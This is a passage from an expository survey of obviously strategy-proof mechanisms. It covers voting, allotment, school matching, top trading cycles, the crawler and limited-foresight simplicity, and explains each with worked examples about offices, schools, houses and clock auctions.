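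The ordinary dictatorship and the rule that picks the lowest ideal are special cases. In an ordinary dictatorship, the central range contains every option. The rule that picks the lowest ideal needs a lowest option to start from, and every voter can stop the rise from there. The full family also includes rules in which a voter can call for a chain of voters to decide between two neighbouring options. All of these rules are Pareto optimal, which means that no other option would be better than the chosen one for somebody and worse for nobody.

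Arribillaga and colleagues independently studied the case with a finite number of options. Every strategy-proof rule under which each option can win can be described as a process that moves up the line of options. The rule specifies which groups of voters can stop the process at each option, and it stops at the first option where the voters whose ideals lie there or lower form such a group. The rule is OSP-implementable if and only if it has the increasing intersection property. Roughly, each decision to stop or go on must have the form of a chain of voters, and some voter who can move the process to a neighbouring option must also be able to keep it from going further.

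Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that each strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike takes the median of the voters' ideals and some fixed numbers, one fewer than the number of voters. With three voters and five possible temperatures, there are 15 ways to choose the two fixed numbers, and so 15 rules. Arribillaga and colleagues' result implies that only five of these are OSP-implementable, those in which both fixed numbers are the same. With 101 voters, there are about 4.6 million rules, and still only five are OSP-implementable.

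The rules that qualify protect a status quo. Suppose both fixed numbers are 20. If some people want it warmer than 20 and others want it cooler, the temperature stays at 20. It changes only if everyone wants to move it in the same direction, and then only as far as the person who wants the smallest change. With ideals of 18, 21 and 22, the result is 20, although two of the three would prefer 21.

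### Dividing a quantity

The results are much better when people share a quantity and each cares only about her own part. Suppose three gardeners must divide six plots. Each has an ideal number of plots and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. One gardener may want four plots and another only one. Workers who divide a fixed number of hours at a fixed wage face the same problem.

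*All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2023) studies sequential allotment rules, a large family of rules for such problems. These are exactly the rules that are strategy-proof, efficient and replacement monotonic. Efficient means that nobody gets more than her ideal if people together want more than there is, and nobody gets less if they want less. Replacement monotonic means that if one person's share goes up when she changes her report, nobody else's goes up, and if it goes down, nobody else's goes down.

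Each of these rules starts from two reference allotments, one for when people want too much in total and one for when they want too little. Suppose there are six plots, and both allotments give Ann, Bea and Cal two each. Ann wants four plots, Bea two and Cal one, which is one too many in total. Bea and Cal want no more than their reference amounts, so they get what they want. Ann gets the remaining three.

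To calculate this, the designer has to know all the ideals at the start. The OSP mechanism asks for them a little at a time:

1. Each gardener in turn can take two plots, ask for more or ask for fewer. Ann asks for more, Bea takes two, and Cal asks for fewer. Ann and Cal provisionally hold two plots each.
2. The designer moves one plot from Cal to Ann. She asks Ann whether three is her ideal or she wants more, and asks Cal whether one is his ideal or he wants fewer.
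3. Ann wants more, but Cal is satisfied with one. Nobody else wants to give up a plot, so the game ends with three plots for Ann, two for Bea and one for Cal.

When Ann asks for more, the worst she can get is the two plots she already holds, and her share never rises above four without her consent. Taking two plots would give her exactly two, and asking for fewer would give her at most two. Asking for more is therefore obviously dominant. The same reasoning applies to Cal in the other direction.

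The reference allotments can differ between people, for example to favour senior workers. Suppose someone's reference share is one unit when people want too little in total and three when they want too much. She can then choose one, two or three units whatever the others want, so people like her choose first. Truth-telling remains obviously dominant even if players see only their own options and choices, so they could play on a website.

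Arribillaga and colleagues prove that a mechanism of this kind exists for every rule in the family, so requiring obvious strategy-proofness rules out none of them. The result differs from voting because a designer can guarantee each gardener an amount whatever the others want, which she can't do for each voter when everyone has to live with the same temperature. But separate shares are not always enough, as the failure of top trading cycles shows.

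### Plans for an uncertain future

A group sometimes has to decide now what to do in each of several possible futures. For example, a town might plan one use for a riverside site if the river floods and another if it doesn't. Such a plan is called an act, and the possible futures are its states. Suppose there are at least three possible uses and each voter ranks acts by subjective expected utility.

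In 2020, Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont characterised the rules that are unanimous and strategy-proof, and found a varied family. In the simplest rule that isn't a dictatorship, Ann chooses how the site is used if there is a flood and Bea chooses how it is used if there isn't. Neither can affect the other's part of the plan, so each should ask for her favourite. In others, the voters' beliefs about the probabilities help determine who decides what.

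Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, prove that only dictatorships are both unanimous and OSP-implementable. To see why the rule with Ann and Bea fails, compare two cases. In the first, Ann wants a park and Bea wants a car park, so the plan is a park after a flood and a car park otherwise. In the second, Ann wants housing and Bea wants a park, so the plan is housing after a flood and a park otherwise. Because the plans differ, any mechanism for this rule must have a move at which Ann or Bea chooses differently in the two cases.

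Suppose Ann makes this move, thinks there is a 50% chance of a flood, and values the park at 1, housing at 0.9 and the car park at 0. If she is honest, she may get the plan with the car park, worth 0.5 to her, whereas if she pretends to want housing, she may get the other plan, worth 0.95. If Bea makes the move instead, the inequality fails in the same way if she likes the park best, the car park almost as much and housing not at all.

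Asking for the park is an easy choice for Ann if she considers only her own part of the plan. It is not obviously dominant, because her worst and best outcomes also depend on what Bea might do with the rest. Bade and Gonczarowski found the same difficulty in auctions. Suppose an auctioneer sells a bottle of wine in one ascending clock auction and then a violin in another. Each auction is OSP by itself, but the two together are not. If you value the wine at $4 and its price is at $3, staying in is not obviously dominant, because you might win neither item if you stay, but might later win the violin for free if you quit.

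## Can matching and assignment rules be obviously strategy-proof?

School places, jobs and offices are harder to divide than the gardeners' plots, because people want particular ones and often have competing claims to them. Top trading cycles and deferred acceptance are two well-known strategy-proof rules for such problems, but in general neither has an OSP mechanism.

### Swapping offices

Suppose Ann has office A, Bea has B and Cal has C, and they want to swap without paying each other. Under top trading cycles, a procedure that Shapley and Scarf published in 1974 and credited to David Gale, everyone points to the owner of their favorite office, possibly themselves. Since everyone points to someone, there is always at least one cycle. Each person in a cycle takes the office of the person they pointed to and leaves, and the others repeat the procedure with the remaining offices.

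Suppose Ann likes B best, Bea likes A best, and Cal ranks the offices B, A, C. Ann and Bea swap, and Cal keeps C. Pointing to A instead of B wouldn't have helped Cal, because Ann and Bea would still have pointed to each other. Honesty is weakly dominant for everyone for the same reason. Any office taken before you leave is part of a cycle you couldn't have broken up, and you get your favourite of the offices that remain.

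Li proves that no OSP mechanism implements this rule for three or more people. By the pruning principle, an OSP mechanism stays OSP when fewer types are possible, so it is enough to find a small set of types for which no OSP mechanism implements the rule. Suppose each person likes their own office least, so each has two possible rankings. Somebody must be the first to have a real choice. Say it is Ann, and she prefers B to C.

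- If she is honest, she may be stuck with A. This happens if Bea likes C best and Cal likes B best, because they swap with each other.
- If she pretends to like C best, she may get C. This happens if Cal likes A best.

Ann prefers C to A, so the best she can get by lying is better than the worst she can get by being honest. The same argument applies to Bea and Cal, so nobody can go first. This is still true if we add people who like their own offices best.

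Two people can trade offices in an OSP mechanism. Ann is asked whether she wants to swap, and if she says yes, Bea is asked too. If Ann prefers Bea's office, saying yes can't leave her with anything worse than her own office, which she keeps if she says no.

Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that, when people may have any strict ranking, top trading cycles is the only efficient, strategy-proof rule that never leaves anyone worse off than at the start. Every OSP rule is strategy-proof, but top trading cycles is not OSP for three or more owners. So no OSP rule for groups of that size can be efficient and also guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

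### Stable matching

In school admissions, applicants don't own places, but schools may rank applicants by how near they live or whether a sibling attends. Economists call these fixed rankings priorities. A matching is stable if no applicant and school would both prefer each other to what the matching gives them. Deferred acceptance, the algorithm behind the medical match, always finds a stable matching. When priorities are fixed, it is also the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for applicants, so no other stable rule can be OSP.

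Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, show that this candidate fails in general. Suppose three schools have one place each:

- X ranks Ann first, then Bea, then Cal.
- Y ranks Bea first, then Cal, then Ann.
- Z ranks Cal first, then Ann, then Bea.

Again, two possible rankings for each applicant are enough. Ann's is either Z, Y, X or Y, X, Z. Bea's is either X, Z, Y or Z, Y, X. Cal's is either Y, X, Z or X, Z, Y.

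Suppose Ann is the first to have a real choice and her true ranking is Y, X, Z. If she is honest, Cal may also apply to Y, which ranks him above her, and she gets X. If she claims to like Z best, Bea and Cal may both apply to X. X keeps Bea, Cal moves on to Z and displaces Ann, and Ann gets Y, her true favourite. Lying may get her Y while honesty may get her only X, so an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can't let her go first. The priorities and rankings look the same from each applicant's position, so Bea and Cal can't go first either.

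The impossibility holds in any market where three schools rank three applicants in this rotating pattern, whatever the other priorities are. If a large number of schools ranked applicants at random, such a pattern would almost certainly appear, and unless applicants vastly outnumbered schools, no stable mechanism would be OSP for more than two applicants. If the schools also report their rankings strategically, no stable mechanism is OSP for the applicants in any market with at least three schools and three applicants.

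Ashlagi and Gonczarowski suggest that better explanations of deferred acceptance may therefore not prevent applicants' mistakes, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It shows that no order of questions removes the need for contingent reasoning, and a good explanation might still help people with that reasoning. They also cite experiments in which applicants behaved more sincerely when they applied step by step, although sincerity isn't a dominant strategy in that version.

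### Priorities that pass

If all schools have the same priorities, deferred acceptance gives the same result as a serial dictatorship, so applicants can choose in turn. An obviously strategy-proof version can also exist when schools disagree somewhat, for example when every school ranks Ann and Bea above everyone else, but some put Ann first and others put Bea first.

1. Ann can take any school that ranks her first, or wait. If she takes one, Bea chooses freely from the rest.
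2. If Ann waits, Bea can take any school that ranks her first, or wait. If she takes one, Ann chooses freely from the rest.
3. If both wait, each must want a school that ranks the other first, so both get their favourites.

Waiting is safe because nobody else can take the schools that rank you first unless you are getting your favourite. The set of schools you can be sure of only grows as you wait, whereas the offer to a bidder in an ascending auction gets worse as the price rises.

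After Ann and Bea leave, the designer can repeat the procedure with the next one or two applicants. This works whenever the designer can divide the applicants into groups of one or two so that all schools rank the groups in the same order. Haluk Ergin studied such priorities in 2002 and called them acyclic. Equivalently, no school ranks some applicant *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* while another ranks *c* above *a*.

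Acyclic priorities are sufficient but not necessary. The two sets of priorities below both contain a cycle and differ only at school X.

| School | Deferred acceptance can be OSP | Deferred acceptance can't be OSP |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ann, Bea, Cal | Ann, Cal, Bea |
| Y | Ann, Cal, Bea | Ann, Cal, Bea |
| Z | Bea, Ann, Cal | Bea, Ann, Cal |

With the priorities in the middle column, the mechanism runs as follows:

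1. Ann can take X or Y, which rank her first. If she does, Bea and Cal use the two-person procedure for the other two schools.
2. If Ann waits, she must want Z. Z ranks her above Cal, so Cal can't get it.
3. Bea can take Z, and Ann then chooses between X and Y, leaving the other for Cal. Or Bea can take X, and Ann gets Z and Cal gets Y.
4. If Bea waits, she must want Y. Cal can take X, in which case Ann gets Z and Bea gets Y.
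5. If Cal waits, he must prefer Y, which ranks him above Bea. Bea now chooses between Z and X, with the same results as in step 3.

Everyone who waits either gets something better or can later have what they turned down.

With the priorities in the right-hand column, Ann and Bea can answer the same opening questions. Suppose Ann turns down X and Y, and Bea turns down Z. Ann must want Z, while Bea and Cal are each competing for X or Y. The designer now has no safe question left:

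- Suppose Ann ranks the schools Z, X, Y, and the designer asks which of X and Y she prefers. If she is honest, Bea may displace her from Z, and she gets X. If she lies, Bea may stay away, and she gets Z.
- Suppose Cal prefers X to Y. If he says so, he may beat Bea to X, only for Bea to move to Z and displace Ann, who then takes X from him. He ends up with Y. If he claims to prefer Y, the same chain of events at Y may push him into X.
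- Suppose Bea ranks the schools Y, Z, X. If she says so, Cal may beat her to Y, and she gets Z. If she claims to rank them X, Y, Z, Cal may beat her to X, and she gets Y. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski find similar failures for her other rankings.

In the middle column, once Ann was waiting for Z, Bea could secure X because X ranked Bea above Cal. That made it safe for her to reveal more. The priorities that fail are arguably more alike than those that pass, since two of the three schools have identical lists. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski therefore thought an exact condition might be hard to find.

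Thomas (2020), in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*, found it. The applicants must again fall into groups that all schools rank in the same order. A group may now have three or more members, but then all schools except two must rank its members identically, and those two may differ only in a fixed pattern of swaps between neighbours. For example, with six schools and applicants *a* to *f*:

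- four schools rank the applicants *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*;
- one ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*, *e*, *d*, *f*;
- one ranks them *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*, *f*, *e*.

Thomas also states the condition as five forbidden patterns in the priorities, four involving three applicants and three schools and one involving four of each. Deferred acceptance has an OSP mechanism exactly when none of them appears. The patterns cover every case in which three applicants each outrank the other two at a different school, so deferred acceptance can't be OSP if three schools favour children who live nearby and three children each live near a different one.

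When an OSP mechanism exists, the designer can build it from the two-person procedure and a version of the three-person one, and nobody has to move more than twice. Thomas had hoped to find cases where more applicants wait at once or move more often, but proved that there are none. There are none because a school can hardly ever guarantee a place to an applicant it doesn't rank first, since someone with higher priority may still apply after other schools have rejected them.

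### Trading priorities

Designers can also use top trading cycles to assign school places, by letting applicants trade their priorities. Each school first belongs to the applicant it ranks highest. When an owner leaves with one school, any others she owned pass to the remaining applicants those schools rank highest.

The two rules can give different results. With the priorities in the middle column, suppose Ann ranks the schools Z-Y-X, Bea Y-Z-X and Cal Y-X-Z. Under deferred acceptance, Cal beats Bea to Y, Bea displaces Ann from Z, and Ann displaces Cal from Y. Ann gets Y, Bea gets Z and Cal gets X, although Ann and Bea would both like to swap. Under top trading cycles, Ann owns X and Y and Bea owns Z, so Ann trades Y for Bea's Z, and Cal still gets X. But this matching isn't stable, because Cal prefers Y to X and Y ranks him above Bea.

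Troyan (2019), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Implementation of Top Trading Cycles*, gave a condition for top trading cycles to have an OSP mechanism: there must be no three people who each outrank the other two at a different object. He presented it as both necessary and sufficient. It is sufficient, but Mandal and Roy (2020), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Implementation of Assignment Rules*, found an example showing that it isn't necessary:

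| Object | Priorities |
|---|---|
| W | Ann, Bea, Cal, Dan |
| X | Ann, Bea, Cal, Dan |
| Y | Dan, Bea, Cal, Ann |
| Z | Dan, Cal, Bea, Ann |

Among Ann, Bea and Cal, Ann ranks highest at X, Bea at Y and Cal at Z, so Troyan's condition fails. But the three can never own those objects at the same time. Dan owns Y and Z at the start. If he takes one of them, only the other passes on, so only one of Bea and Cal becomes an owner. To leave with W or X, he must trade with Ann, who then leaves too.

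Mandal and Roy show that the right condition is dual ownership, meaning that at every stage trading can reach, at most two people own everything left. The two owners can then follow the procedure Ann and Bea used with the schools, taking something they own or waiting. An owner who waits keeps what she owns and may inherit more, so the designer may have to ask her many times.

Top trading cycles meets this condition with both sets of priorities for X, Y and Z in the earlier table, since only Ann and Bea own anything at the start and only two people remain once somebody leaves. Deferred acceptance meets its own condition with only one of the sets. Troyan suggests that top trading cycles may be rarely used because his condition is unlikely to hold in most applications. But many school systems use deferred acceptance, whose condition is also very restrictive, so a lack of obvious strategy-proofness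 can't by itself explain why designers prefer one to the other.

Mandal and Roy's theorem also covers the hierarchical exchange rules that Szilvia Pápai introduced in 2000, in which an object's next owner depends on what the previous owner took. A rule is OSP-implementable, efficient and non-bossy exactly when it is a hierarchical exchange rule with dual ownership. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change what others get without changing what she gets herself.

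Some OSP rules are bossy. Suppose Ann picks an office first, and Bea picks next if Ann prefers B to C, while Cal picks next if she doesn't. If Ann takes A, her ranking of B and C doesn't affect which office she gets, but it decides whether Bea or Cal picks next. The rule is OSP and efficient, so Mandal and Roy's description leaves it out only because it is bossy. Bade and Gonczarowski describe all the efficient OSP assignment rules, including bossy ones. In some of these, one person can be a "lurker", who could take any object except one but waits to see whether she can have that one.

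### Taking turns in a random order

When nobody has a prior claim to anything, a designer can use random priority, which draws an order at random and lets people choose in turn. Pycia and Troyan (2016), in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, prove that in problems without transfers, random priority is the only mechanism that is OSP, efficient and symmetric. A symmetric mechanism treats everyone alike before the draw, so two people who rank the options the same way have the same chances.

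Other mechanisms satisfy two of the three conditions. Giving everybody a random room is OSP and symmetric, but it is not efficient because people may want to swap afterwards. Choosing in alphabetical order is OSP and efficient, but it is not symmetric because it favours people whose names come early in the alphabet. Collecting everyone's rankings and having a computer draw the order is symmetric and efficient, and it gives everyone the same chances as random priority, but it is not OSP.

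Pycia and Troyan offer the theorem as an explanation for the popularity of random priority. It explains the popularity of taking turns better than that of the list version, which a large school system is more likely to use. The theorem also concerns problems in which the designer has no reason to favour anyone, so it does not help a school that wants to admit siblings first. A 2019 draft still included a version of the theorem, with "simple to play" in place of OSP, but their published 2023 article omits it.

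### The crawler

Owners can trade more easily if their preferences are single-peaked, like the coworkers' preferences about temperature. Suppose people own houses of different sizes and each has an ideal size. Li's proof for top trading cycles doesn't work here, because it requires everyone to like their own house least. With three houses, the owner of the middle one can't like hers least, since at least one of the others must be further from her ideal size.

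Top trading cycles is OSP-implementable for up to three owners with such preferences, but not in general for more. Sophie Bade's *Matching with single peaked preferences* (2019) introduces a different rule, the crawler, that works for any number. The designer asks the owners in order of house size, starting with the smallest, whether they want to move to a larger house. The first person who doesn't gets her favourite of the remaining houses, which is either her own or a smaller one. If she takes a smaller one, its occupant and everyone between it and her old house "crawl" up to the next larger remaining house. The procedure then starts again with those who remain.

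Suppose Ann owns the small house and wants the medium one, Bea owns the medium house and wants the large one, and Cal owns the large house and wants the small one. Ann and Bea both want something larger, so Cal is the first to stop, and he takes the small house. Ann then moves up to the medium house and Bea to the large one, so everyone gets their favourite.

Cal can take any smaller house because its occupant has already said that she wants to move up. Waiting is also safe. If your favourite remaining house is larger than yours, stopping now gets you at best your own house, since smaller ones are further from your ideal. If you wait, you either keep your house or crawl to the next one up, which is closer to your ideal.

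The crawler is efficient and never leaves anyone worse off than at the start. Tamura's *Obviously Strategy-proof Rules for Object Reallocation* shows that, under single-peaked preferences, the OSP rules with these two properties are exactly the "crawler-jumper" rules. *The crawler* (2022) proves that if the houses have no owners and the designer assigns the starting houses at random, the crawler gives everyone the same chance of getting each house as random priority does. In an experiment in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026), the step-by-step crawler produced more efficient results than top trading cycles.

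The crawler isn't OSP when everyone submits a ranking at the same time. Honesty is still weakly dominant in this version, but the game can have other Nash equilibria, which are combinations of reports where nobody can gain by changing only their own. Kurashita (2026), in *The lattice structure of the crawler*, proves that everyone likes the honest outcome at least as much as any other equilibrium outcome, and likes every equilibrium outcome at least as much as keeping their own house.

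The outcomes in between form a complete lattice. If you take any two equilibrium outcomes and give each person whichever of their two houses they like better, no two people get the same house, and the result is another equilibrium outcome. The same is true if you give each person the house they like less. Suppose four people own houses 1 to 4, in order of size. The owners of houses 1 and 2 like each other's houses best, and so do the owners of houses 3 and 4. There are four equilibrium outcomes: both pairs swap, only the first pair swaps, only the second pair swaps, or neither does. Nobody can start a swap alone, so if everyone claims to like their own house best, they can get stuck without trading.

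Top trading cycles lacks this structure. Suppose Ann owns the small house, Bea the medium one and Cal the large one. Ann and Bea prefer larger houses, while Cal ranks them medium, small, large. If everyone is honest, Bea and Cal swap, and Ann keeps the small house. But if Bea ranks her own house first and Cal ranks Ann's first, Ann and Cal swap. This is also an equilibrium, because Ann gets her favorite house and neither Bea nor Cal can gain by changing their report alone. Ann prefers this equilibrium to the honest one, while Bea and Cal prefer the honest one. Top trading cycles is OSP-implementable in this three-person case, so even if a rule has an OSP mechanism, submitting honest rankings may not give everyone their best equilibrium outcome.

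## How far ahead must a player look?

A strategy that forces a win in chess is obviously dominant, however hard it is to find. Pycia and Troyan use this example to argue that Li's criterion leaves out a large part of what makes games hard. A player with an obviously dominant strategy doesn't need contingent reasoning, but she still has to work out all her own future moves. Li treats planning those moves as a separate difficulty.

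Mechanisms can be hard in the same way. Pycia and Troyan give the example of a millipede game in which Ann and Bea each get one of 100 objects. They take turns, and at each turn the designer offers the player one object, which she can clinch or pass up. Ann's offers start at object 1 and count up, while Bea's start at object 100 and count down. If one of them clinches during her first 50 turns, the other can choose any object she could have clinched before. If the first clinch comes later, the other player can choose any remaining object.

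Suppose Ann likes object 100 best, then object 1, then 2, 3 and so on, with 99 last. The designer offers her object 1. Passing is obviously dominant, because if Bea clinches early, Ann can go back to object 1, and if Bea clinches late, Ann can pick from the 99 objects Bea didn't take, which include at least one of 1 and 100. But once Ann has passed, she may be offered only worse objects for dozens of turns, and she has to trace the game through all of them to see that passing was safe. The designer can't shorten the first 100 moves much, because the objects one player can get depend on where the other's favourite lies in the list.

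### Plans that stop short

Pycia and Troyan's remedy is to let players plan only part of the way. Every information set where a player moves has a planning horizon, which is a set of her own information sets. It always includes the present one and may include later ones. A partial plan names an action for each information set in the horizon and leaves the rest open. The plan is simply dominant if

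worst outcome of following the plan within the horizon ≥ best outcome of taking any other action now.

Both outcomes allow for anything the other players might do and anything the player herself might do at the points she hasn't planned for, including mistakes.

Each time a player moves, she makes a new plan, which may contradict the old one. She carries out only the first action of each plan. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage distinguished people who look before they leap, with a complete plan for every eventuality, from people who cross each bridge when they come to it. Standard game theory describes the first kind of person, and Pycia and Troyan wanted to describe the second. They take no position on whether the player knows that she will revise her plan. She needs the later part of the plan only to see that her present action is a good one.

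They mostly study horizons that cover a fixed number *k* of future moves, and give names to three cases:

- If a player can plan all her future moves, simple dominance is the same as obvious dominance, and the mechanism is OSP.
- If she can plan her present move and her next one, a mechanism with simply dominant plans is one-step simple.
- If she can plan only her present move, such a mechanism is strongly obviously strategy-proof.

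According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), researchers in active systems theory, a field that developed in parallel with mechanism design, have studied limited planning horizons since the 1980s, though they never formulated a criterion like Li's.

### The clock auction for short-sighted bidders

Suppose a painting is worth $10 to you, the clock shows $6, and the price could climb as high as $15. If you quit now, your payoff is zero. The table shows the minimum payoff you are guaranteed if you stay.

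| Moves you can plan | Your plan at $6 | Worst outcome of staying |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Stay until the price reaches $10, then quit | $0 |
| This one and the next | Stay now, quit at $7 | $0 |
| This one only | Stay now | Lose $5 |

If you plan one future move, you either win before the price rises again or quit at $7 with nothing. Staying is therefore at least as good as quitting, and the plan is simply dominant. When the clock reaches $7, you make a new plan, to stay now and quit at $8. You go on like this until the price reaches $10, when staying can't give you more than the zero you get by quitting. You never look more than a dollar ahead, but you behave exactly like a bidder who planned everything from the start, so the ascending auction is one-step simple.

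An ascending clock auction is generally not strongly obviously strategy-proof. Suppose you value the item at $10 and the clock is at $6. Staying in isn't simply dominant, because if you can't plan your later moves, you can't rule out staying until $15 and losing $5. Quitting isn't either, because it gives you zero, while staying might win you the item at once for a gain of $4. Quitting is simply dominant if the clock opens above your value, for example at $12, because staying in can't gain you anything whatever you do later.

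### Which rules need foresight?

A plan that is simply dominant for a short horizon can be extended to one that is simply dominant for any longer horizon. Adding a future move to the plan rules out some of the player's own mistakes, so the worst outcome of following the plan can only improve or stay the same, and the best outcome of a deviation does not change. Every strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism is therefore one-step simple, and every one-step simple mechanism is OSP.

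For the binary allocation problems in which Li found that only personal-clock auctions are OSP, any choice rule that the designer can implement for players with unlimited foresight also works under one-step simplicity, where players look one move ahead. A player can always quit when her price gets worse, so the plan "stay now, quit next time" guarantees her at least what she would get by quitting at once.

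This isn't true of every problem. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal are to get one object each, and consider this millipede game:

1. Ann can take X or pass.
2. If Ann passes, Bea can take X or one other object, or pass in the hope of getting P.
3. If Bea passes, Cal can take P or one other object, or pass in the hope of getting Q or X.
4. If Cal passes, the designer offers Ann only Z.
5. If Ann turns down Z as well, she can secure W or X by her following turn.

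Suppose Ann ranks W first, X second and Z third. She should pass at step 1, but she has to plan two more moves to see why. If she can plan only one, she can either plan to take Z, which is worse than X, or plan to turn Z down, after which she may make a mistake at the next move. The game is OSP and two-step simple, but it isn't one-step simple.

Pycia and Troyan prove in the *Supplement to "A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design"* (2023) that no one-step simple game implements the same rule. They show that any such game would have to open in much the same way and then make Ann a second offer. That offer couldn't include X, because Bea gave up X in the hope of P, and Cal gave up P in the hope of X or Q. If Ann took X and Bea got P, Cal might get neither X nor Q. Without X, one-step simplicity would require the designer to offer Ann both W and Z. But if Bea likes P best and Cal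 likes Q best, the rule gives Ann X even though she prefers W, whereas in the new game she would take W.

Pycia and Troyan then add more objects and turns to this game. For every *k*, this gives a rule that a designer can implement for players who plan *k* + 1 moves ahead but not for players who plan *k*.

They also describe the one-step simple millipede games. Each of these is equivalent to a monotonic one, and every monotonic one is one-step simple. A millipede game is monotonic if a player who passes can be sure that, when she next moves or when the game ends, the designer will let her have one of two things:

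- everything that she could have clinched when she passed, or
- everything that was possible for her when she passed but that she couldn't yet clinch.

The game with the two flatmates and three rooms meets this condition, because if you pass up A and B, you get either the same choice again or C. The game with 100 objects doesn't meet it, because if Ann passes up object 1, she may next see only object 2.

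Monotonic games are also easier to run. At each turn, the designer can tell a player what she may take now and promise that passing will lead to one of those two sets of options at her next turn. In the game with 100 objects, he would have to explain the whole sequence.

### One choice from a menu

A player who can't plan any future moves can't safely wait for a better choice. Suppose the designer offers her room A now, or a choice between B and C later. She likes B best and C least. She should obviously wait and then take B, but if she can't plan her next move, she has to allow for the possibility that she will take C. To protect this player, the designer has to offer her all the rooms at once.

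Pycia and Troyan again assume rich preferences, except that rankings must now respect obvious comparisons, such as more money being better. They prove that every strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism is then equivalent to one in which the designer approaches players one after another, and each moves at most once. Each player the designer approaches picks from a menu, which settles her outcome. The menu may depend on earlier players' choices. If it has only two outcomes, the designer can also let the player take one of them or pass, and if she passes, later players may decide between the two.

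Serial dictatorships and random priority fit this description, as do the votes that Pycia and Troyan found to be OSP when voters may have any ranking. A dictator makes one choice, and each member in the chain of committee members deciding on a grant moves only once, so neither has later moves to plan. For such votes, a designer who requires strong obvious strategy-proofness gives up nothing more than one who requires only obvious strategy-proofness.

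When money is involved, the menu consists of objects with prices. A seller with one painting goes from buyer to buyer and names a price to each, perhaps a different one each time, and the first to accept gets it. Pycia and Troyan call this a sequential posted price mechanism and offer their theorem as an explanation for why posted prices are popular. They mention that eBay, which began as an auction site, moved heavily towards posted prices in the 2000s. The theorem fits this history but doesn't show that buyers left auctions because they found them hard to plan for. A fixed price also saves a buyer from waiting days for an auction to end.

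Strong obvious strategy-proofness also suits people who can plan ahead but don't trust themselves to follow the plan. A bidder who knows that she gets carried away in auctions might reasonably fear the $15 price in the table, but she has no reason to fear a single offer of a painting at $7.

In exchange, the seller can no longer use the bidding to find out who values the painting most. If the first buyer accepts at $7, the seller never learns that the next one would have paid $12. Under their assumption about rich preferences, Pycia and Troyan conclude that no strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism always sells to the person with the highest value if there are at least two bidders and at least three possible values. In *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2024) study bidders who differ only in how much they value the item, and find that such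 a mechanism exists for up to four possible values.

In the earlier auction with two bidders and values of $1, $2 and $3, changing one price removes the need to plan ahead. In the version with four questions, bidder 1 pays $3 if both bidders stay until the end. If his value is $2 and he stays in by mistake, he loses $1, so he needs to plan ahead. If the auctioneer charges him $2 instead, a bidder whose value is $2 or $3 can never pay more than that value, whatever the bidder does later, so nobody with a reason to stay needs to plan. The bidder with the highest value still wins. This works only because there are few possible values and the prices can fall in the gaps between them.

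### What does the player have to know?

Pycia and Troyan prove a version of Li's theorem about understanding for players with limited planning horizons. In their version, a player at an information set *I* can't distinguish two games if the information sets in her planning horizon come in the same order in both games, offer her matching actions and allow the same outcomes after each action.

Everything outside her horizon may differ between indistinguishable games, including the other players, their moves and her own later moves. Her plan is simply dominant at *I* if and only if, in every such game, any strategy that follows the plan within her horizon does at least as well from *I* onward as any strategy that takes a different action at *I*, whatever the others do.

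The proof resembles Li's. If the plan isn't simply dominant, one can construct a game in which chance makes all the moves outside the horizon. The player can't tell this game from the original, and for some combination of chance moves she would have done better with a different plan.

The theorem implies that a designer can explain the rules a little at a time. When the clock shows $6, an auctioneer could tell you only this: "If you quit, you get nothing. If you stay, you may win at the price showing, or I will ask you again at $7, and you can quit then." You don't need to know how many bidders there are, how high the clock can go or what happens after $7. In an auction that is OSP but not one-step simple, the auctioneer would have to describe more of the sequence before you could see that staying was safe.

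### Who sets the horizon?

Pycia and Troyan assume the horizon, so their theory gives a different answer for each value of *k* and doesn't determine which value describes real people. Their theorems are about games in which a player's present choice is best whatever happens beyond her horizon, so they don't have to specify what she expects to happen there. Philippe Jehiel's 1995 and 2001 models of limited foresight do specify this, by assuming that players' forecasts are correct. Without some assumption about expectations, Pycia and Troyan's theory can explain why chess isn't simple but can't predict how anyone will play it.

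Ferraioli and Ventre disagree with Pycia and Troyan about how a short-sighted player should reason. Suppose values are whole dollars from $1 to $5, the object is worth $4 to you, the clock shows $2, and you can plan only this move and the next. Pycia and Troyan let you justify staying by planning to quit at $3, even though you will actually stay at $3. Ferraioli and Ventre require you to plan what you will actually do, which is to stay at both prices. You must then allow for the possibility that your future self will stay in at $5 and lose $1. Quitting now would give you zero, so staying isn't dominant under their definition.

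This version is much harder for auctions to satisfy. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that in binary allocation problems, any mechanism for players who plan *k* moves ahead can be reduced to one that asks each player at most *k* + 2 questions, the last of which can make only a limited difference to her outcome. To sell one object to the bidder with the highest value when there are 100 possible values, the auctioneer needs bidders who can plan 48 moves ahead. If they can plan fewer and the values are far enough apart, no auction that is simple for them can guarantee any fixed share of the highest value. Whether a clock auction is simple for a short-sighted bidder thus depends on whether she trusts herself to reconsider sensibly at each price. The two definitions agree for players who can plan all their future moves and for players who can plan none.

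Ferraioli and Ventre also say that one-step simple mechanisms and OSP mechanisms are the same in every problem, so Pycia and Troyan's scale has no intermediate level. This equivalence holds for the auctions but not in general. In the game with W, X and Z, Ann has an obviously dominant strategy but no one-step plan that shows it.

Counting moves is a rough measure of difficulty. In a "mate in two" chess problem, the solver must find a move for White that forces checkmate on the next move, whatever Black replies. The solution is one-step dominant, since White plans one move now and one after each reply, but some of these problems take good players a long time. In an auction where the clock rises a cent at a time, a bidder might have to move a thousand times before the price reaches $10, but she can state her complete plan in one sentence. Pycia and Troyan's definition allows other kinds of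 horizon, such as the set of future decisions that take less than a certain amount of computation, but their main results use horizons measured in moves.

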